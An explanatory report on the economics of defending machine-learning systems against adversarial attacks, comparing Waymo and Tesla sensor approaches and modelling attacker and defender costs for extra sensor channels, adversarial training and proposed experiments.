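The available safety figures favour Waymo but can't settle the question. According to Waymo's safety report, which Electrek cites, the company's cars had 94% fewer serious-injury crashes over 220 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had. Electrek, which openly sides with Waymo here, says Tesla's robotaxis crash about three times as often as human drivers, even with a safety monitor on board. The two services also differ in their software, maps, routes and amount of driving. Srikanth Thirumalai of Waymo told Fortune (2025) that nobody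 could compare his company's system statistically with another because comparable safety metrics didn't exist.

NHTSA's investigation of about 3.2 million Teslas may provide better evidence about radar. The regulator has asked for the data and correspondence behind an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". Playtech notes that the document isn't public and that its title could be literal, ironic or about one narrow technical case, so the title doesn't show that Tesla regretted removing the radar.

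### Deliberate attack

Musk's point about sensor contention, Elluswamy's about the information in the cameras, and Dolgov's about the dust storm all concern ordinary driving, not attackers. But a sensor suite that copes well with fog may still be easy to deceive, so neither company's argument settles how well its sensors would resist an attack.

Part of Musk's argument is stronger when an attacker causes the disagreement. Each added sensor gives an attacker another one to blind, so a car that stops at every disagreement becomes easier to stop. His question of which sensor wins is also hard to answer when only two sensors measure the same thing. But a camera-only car has no other kind of sensor to check a false image against. When Cheng and colleagues put a printed pattern on a vehicle, the camera-only detector's score for it fell more than the scores of the detectors that also had LiDAR.

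Waymo's examples don't support a strict agreement rule either. Its sensors are most valuable when only one of them detects the danger, as in the dust storm. Plausible false data would also be much harder to identify than an obvious fault like the branch on the sensor.

Waymo also uses detailed stored maps as an input alongside its sensors, and a sticker at the roadside can't alter them. A map could help expose a false road sign or a wall that shouldn't be there, but it can't confirm that a pedestrian is there, and it may be out of date after roadworks.

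## Comparing the burdens of attacker and defender

Whether an extra channel is worth buying for security depends on the defender's costs and the attacker's, which grow differently. The defender pays for every unit and every genuine use, although nobody will attack most of them. The attacker pays once to develop a method and then a smaller amount for each attempt.

Suppose a bank takes 10 million calls a year, an extra check costs 10 cents per call, and one call in 10,000 is an attack (invented figures). The bank then spends $1 million a year on the check, or $1,000 per attack, while an attacker with a face and voice generator might spend $50 per attempt. The check can still be worth the money if a successful fraud costs much more than $1,000.

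### When an attack stops paying

An attempt is worth making if the chance of success, p, times the gain, G, exceeds the cost of the attempt, c. Failure may also cost something, F, such as a fine or a lost tool. Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, model the decision as a game between attacker and defender. In their model, a rational attacker attacks only if

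$$p > \frac{c + F}{G + F}$$

The invented phantom attack on three sensors costs $800 per attempt. If the attacker gains $20,000 from a staged insurance claim and faces no penalty for failure, the attack is profitable above a success rate of 4%. Requiring all three sensors to agree therefore deters the attack if the sensors fail independently (a 3% success rate), but not if they always fail together (20%). If each failure costs the attacker a further $1,000, the threshold rises to 8.6%.

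Samsinger and colleagues expect the threshold to be close to zero in practice, because most crimes of this kind go unpunished and the gain is much larger than the running costs. Attackers would then try whenever they had even a slight chance of success. This is plausible for someone who uploads altered files from another country, but less plausible for someone who has to set up equipment beside a road, because they pay more for each attempt and are more likely to be arrested.

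Development costs deter only attackers who haven't paid them yet. Samsinger and colleagues assume that attackers pay these costs whether or not they attack, so the costs don't affect the decision to attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Defense Game for NextG Signal Classification* (2022), which models the jamming of wireless signals, includes them in the cost of attacking. In that model, as development costs rise, the attacker attacks less often and the defender can choose a weaker defence.

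Developing the phantom attack costs $100,000. With independent sensors, the attacker loses an average of $200 per attempt and never recovers the development cost. With fully dependent sensors, the attacker gains $3,200 per attempt and recovers it after 32 attempts. Someone who downloads a finished attack kit has no development cost to recover.

### When protection pays for itself

For the defender, an extra channel is worth its cost if

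$$(a_0 - a_1)\,L > \frac{K}{T} + M$$

Here a₀ and a₁ are the numbers of successful attacks per year without and with the channel, and L is the loss from each successful attack. K is the initial cost, T is the number of years the equipment lasts, and M is the yearly cost of upkeep, false alarms and lost service.

Suppose a carmaker spends $50 million to add a sensor to 100,000 cars, at $500 per car. If the sensor cuts successful attacks from 1,000 to 100 a year and each attack causes a loss of $20,000, it prevents $18 million in losses a year. But if attackers share a kit that also works against the new sensor, attacks might fall only to 600 a year, which would prevent $8 million in losses. The table also shows the effect of yearly costs of $50 per car for upkeep and $10 per car for false alarms.

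| | Attacks fall to 100 a year | Attacks fall to 600 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Loss avoided each year | $18 million | $8 million |
| Payback, equipment only | 2.8 years | 6.25 years |
| Payback with upkeep | 3.8 years | 16.7 years |
| Payback with upkeep and false alarms | 4.2 years | 25 years |

Running costs matter most when the defence works badly, because the saving is then small and they use up most of it. With the kit in circulation, the sensor would probably not pay for itself before the cars were scrapped.

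If the cars last ten years, the sensor has to prevent 550 attacks a year to break even, or one for every 180 cars. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched a database of more than 1,600 reported AI failures of all kinds and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". Such a database can't include attacks that nobody noticed or reported, but these results don't support assuming hundreds of attacks a year on one fleet.

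The severity of attacks can matter more than their number. If each attack caused a $10 million loss, for instance through a fatal crash, the same sensor would break even by preventing just over one a year. A carmaker's case for an extra channel is therefore likely to depend on rare, very harmful attacks, whose frequency is the hardest to estimate.

### How attackers choose their methods

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers weigh costs against benefits and use simple methods when these work. They examined phishing pages that imitate well-known companies. In July 2022, a commercial detector that combines several image classifiers marked 9,174 pages as uncertain. The researchers went through about half of these, stopping once they had found 100 that might be adversarial inputs.

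The attackers mostly used tricks that took little effort. They changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped images on 20 and left out the company's name on 16, sometimes combining several of these. The researchers found no evidence that the attackers had used gradients.

This is good evidence that simple tricks are common, but weaker evidence that attackers never use gradients. The sample contained only pages the detector was unsure about, so it would have missed any attack that made the detector confidently wrong, as a well-optimised one might. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge in the slides for their 2023 conference talk that they can't yet prove the claim in their title. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim for systems that detect network intrusions, but relies on earlier work by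 Apruzzese rather than new evidence.

Attackers without gradients can still search for weaknesses. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best one. The head of AI at the security company Sophos, quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues, says the optimisation costs less than building a tool that produces varied attacks without leaving a recognisable trace.

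If simple tricks already fool a single channel, a second channel that stops them may be worth adding even though an expert could defeat both. A defender deciding whether to add one therefore doesn't necessarily need to judge it against the most sophisticated attack in the literature.

Facebook's spam defence shows how several checks can make attackers work harder without a new sensor. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, a post has to get past four layers, which look for automation, illegitimate access to an account, abnormal activity and prohibited content. Together, the layers work like an "all" rule. Spammers usually can't tell which layer blocked a post, so they have to try many different changes.

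A bank could copy this by not telling a rejected caller whether the face or the voice check had failed. The attacker would learn less from each attempt, but a genuine customer wouldn't know whether to turn on a light or move closer to the microphone.

### Displacement

A defence may move attackers to another route instead of stopping them. If several routes lead to the same gain, the attacker's cost is the cost of the cheapest one. For the bank's attackers, forging both face and voice costs $11,100 per successful fraud. But 20% of them can answer the security questions, so if each call costs $50, that route costs only $250 per success.

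Attackers often have an easier route that doesn't involve machine learning. Raff, Benaroch and Farris point out in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that someone who wants to change a patient's cancer diagnosis can alter the medical record instead of manipulating the scan. Similarly, someone who wants a robotaxi to stop can step in front of it. Making a phantom attack harder therefore protects the car only against people who have a reason not to step in front of it, such as a wish to remain unseen.

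Attackers can also move to a different victim. If, in the example, 600 of the 900 attacks that the carmaker prevents hit other makes of car instead, the carmaker still avoids $18 million in losses, but society avoids only $6 million. That just covers the cost of upkeep and false alarms, so society never recovers the $50 million. Displacement falls if all carmakers add the sensor, because attackers then have fewer easy targets.

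### Who pays and who benefits

The developer pays for engineering and tests, and usually passes the cost of the sensor on to the buyer. Users also put up with false alarms, delays and, in the bank's case, extra data collection. Bystanders don't pay for the defence, but the car may hit a pedestrian, and a driver behind may run into it when it brakes for an obstacle that isn't there.

A developer who doesn't bear the whole loss will buy too little protection. Suppose the carmaker pays only 30% of the loss from each attack, and victims and their insurers pay the rest. Preventing 900 attacks a year then saves the carmaker $5.4 million, less than the $6 million annual cost of upkeep and false alarms. If the carmaker has to cover those running costs, it will reject the sensor, even though the sensor would pay for itself in 4.2 years if everyone's losses counted. Liability rules or a legal requirement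 could correct this, but a requirement could also force people to pay for a sensor that prevents very few attacks.

Neither formula determines how much risk is acceptable. In the NIST guide *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe risk in terms of the threat and the severity of the outcome, but they do not recommend how much to tolerate, because that depends on the application.

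### A new channel or a stronger old one

The defender could instead spend the money on hardening the existing channel, for example through adversarial training. This usually makes the system less accurate on ordinary inputs, so its benefit depends on how many inputs are attacks. The hardened model is the better choice if the share of adversarial inputs exceeds

$$\rho = \frac{\Delta_{\text{acc}}}{\Delta_{\text{acc}} + w\,\Delta_{\text{rob}}}$$

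where Δ_acc is the accuracy lost on ordinary inputs, Δ_rob is the accuracy gained on attacked ones, and w is how many times as costly an error on an attacked input is.

Samsinger and colleagues weight all errors equally (w = 1). In one well-known case, hardening lowered a network's accuracy on small photographs from 95.2% to 87.3%, and they estimate that hardening breaks even when about 17% of inputs are adversarial. They think the real share may be as low as 1%, in which case a rational defender might keep the unhardened model even if attackers attack whenever they can.

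That conclusion depends heavily on w. If an error under attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the break-even point drops from 17% to about 0.2%. That ratio seems more realistic for a bank, where an ordinary error annoys a customer but a successful attack may empty an account.

Raff and colleagues also advise most companies against robust models, partly because of the cost of training them. They estimate that an ordinary model costs between $40 and $100,000 to train, and that a robust one can need 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing. At 100 to 1,000 times the cost, the robust version of a $10,000 model would cost $1–10 million. Spread over 100,000 cars, that is $10–100 per car, compared with $500 for the sensor in the example. Robust training is therefore expensive for a small company but may be cheap for a large fleet, though retraining repeats the cost.

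They recommend other measures first. A company can require users to register with a credit card, add hand-written rules, check a random sample of decisions, or retrain the model regularly so that old attacks stop working. These measures also create work for users or staff, but they don't require a new sensor. Neither Raff and colleagues nor Samsinger and colleagues compare hardening with adding a sensor.

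The rooftop-object experiments by Tu and colleagues measured the effects of adding a camera to LiDAR and of adversarial training. The camera helped against an attacker who ignored it. But on the larger dataset, an attacker who targeted both sensors succeeded more often than one facing LiDAR alone, until adversarial training cut the two-sensor attack's success rate from 50% to 11%.

It doesn't follow that hardening the LiDAR alone would have been enough. A fair comparison would also need to test a hardened LiDAR-only detector against the same attacker and compare the price of each option.

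The order in which a developer buys defences also matters. Suppose that hardening costs the carmaker $5 million, cuts attacks from 1,000 to 500 a year, and adds $2 million a year in losses from ordinary errors. After those losses, it saves $8 million a year, so it pays for itself in about eight months. If the new sensor then prevents 90% of the remaining attacks, it saves $9 million a year, or $3 million after running costs, and takes 16.7 years to pay for itself, compared with 4.2 years without hardening. A developer should therefore judge a new channel by the attacks it would stop after cheaper measures are in place.

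### How can researchers measure attacker effort in one unit?

The cost model needs an amount of money, which researchers rarely report. Of the 88 papers on attacks and defences that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, 27% didn't mention costs, only three gave an amount in dollars, and none counted human effort.

Many researchers instead count queries to the model, which can be misleading. In a 2021 competition to evade seven phishing detectors, the winners used 320 queries and the third-placed contestant used 608. But the winners were a team of two who finished after 42 days, or 84 person-days, while the third-placed contestant worked alone and finished after 12 days. The difference in effort is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because the winners spent part of the time waiting to see what their rivals would do.

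Apruzzese and colleagues suggest estimating effort from the time it takes to write the attack's code, which developers' version-control records could help measure. This would miss the work of building and placing physical objects. Laboratory success rates also need adjusting, because *FRAME* (2025), which presents a risk-assessment framework, found that digital attacks succeeded more often than physical ones in every field it covered.

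An experiment could randomly assign teams of similar skill to attack systems with one, two or three channels, and log their hours, purchases, queries and failed attempts. Researchers would convert these into money at fixed rates and count development separately. This measure of cost would be useful if results from a second group of teams put the defences in the same order.

### Can developers measure dependence before deployment?

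Knight and Leveson tested random inputs rather than attacks. Zhu and colleagues' boards fooled each sensor so reliably that the results show little about whether the sensors' failures depend on each other.

A better test would use attacks of medium strength that each fool a single channel in perhaps 20% to 50% of attempts. The developer would record the result on every channel for each attempt, then compare the joint success rate with the product of the separate rates. In the three-sensor example, about three of 100 attempts would fool all three sensors if the sensors failed independently, and 20 would if their failures were fully dependent.

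Very low joint success rates are much harder to establish. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent attempts, even if none succeeds. It is more important to test whether the measured dependence predicts the results of new attacks. After the developer has published a prediction, a separate team could design attacks to try to prove it wrong.

### How fast does the attacker's cost fall?

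Costs are fixed in Samsinger and colleagues' game, but attack tools and generators improve while a car or a bank's system is in use. Suppose the cost of a successful phantom attack starts at $26,667 and halves every year. After about five months it would fall below an attacker's gain of $20,000, so a sensor meant to last ten years would deter such attackers only for those first five months.

Biggio and colleagues' method of simulating better forgeries can show how good a fake has to be to get through, but not when such fakes will become available or what they will cost. To find out, researchers could keep single-channel and multi-channel versions of several defended systems unchanged and have new teams attack them every six months, with the same budget and whatever tools are then on sale. If the cost of attacking the multi-channel versions falls faster than the cost of attacking the single-channel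 ones, the extra channels are losing value.

### Which k of n is best when attackers adapt?

Suppose the invented phantom and hiding attacks do equal harm and the attacker picks the more successful one. If the sensors are independent, two of three is the best rule, because the attacker succeeds 25% of the time, compared with 72% under an "all" or "any" rule. If a hiding attack does ten times as much harm as a phantom attack, the "any" rule is best, before counting false alarms. Its worst case is 72 units of harm per 100 attempts, compared with 250 under two of three and 720 under the "all" rule.

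Game theorists have studied simpler versions of this choice. Samsinger and colleagues let the defender switch at random between an ordinary and a hardened model, and show that under some conditions random switching is the only stable outcome. It is less clear whether a random choice of k would help, since a car that brakes unpredictably may itself be dangerous.

Researchers could test this in a simulator over many rounds. One team would choose the rule, and another would see it and choose between phantom and hiding attacks. The score would combine the harm from attacks and false alarms. The experiment should compare a fixed k, a randomly changing k, and separate rules for emergency braking and gentle slowing, with both independent and dependent sensors.

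### Who should pay for joint-attack tests?

Few researchers have tested joint attacks, partly because the tests are expensive and commercial systems are hard to access. Only 20% of the papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed included experiments on real machine-learning systems. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues also warn that the threats academics study don't always match how companies use AI.

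A single carmaker may not have enough reason to pay for a test. Suppose a test costs $2 million and reveals a weakness in a sensor that five carmakers use, saving each of them $1 million. The test saves them $5 million in total, but a carmaker that paid for it alone would lose $1 million, so each would prefer another to pay. They could share the cost, or a regulator or insurers could pay for the test and recover the money through fees.

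Apruzzese and colleagues propose that companies offer rewards for reported weaknesses and give researchers diagrams of their systems. Rewards work well for people who can test at home, but they don't provide a closed road or a car full of sensors. A trial could randomly assign comparable car models to tests funded by manufacturers, a shared industry fund or a regulator, with the same budget and access. It would compare how many confirmed weaknesses testers found per dollar under each arrangement, how many the manufacturers fixed within a year, and how many they allowed the testers to publish.
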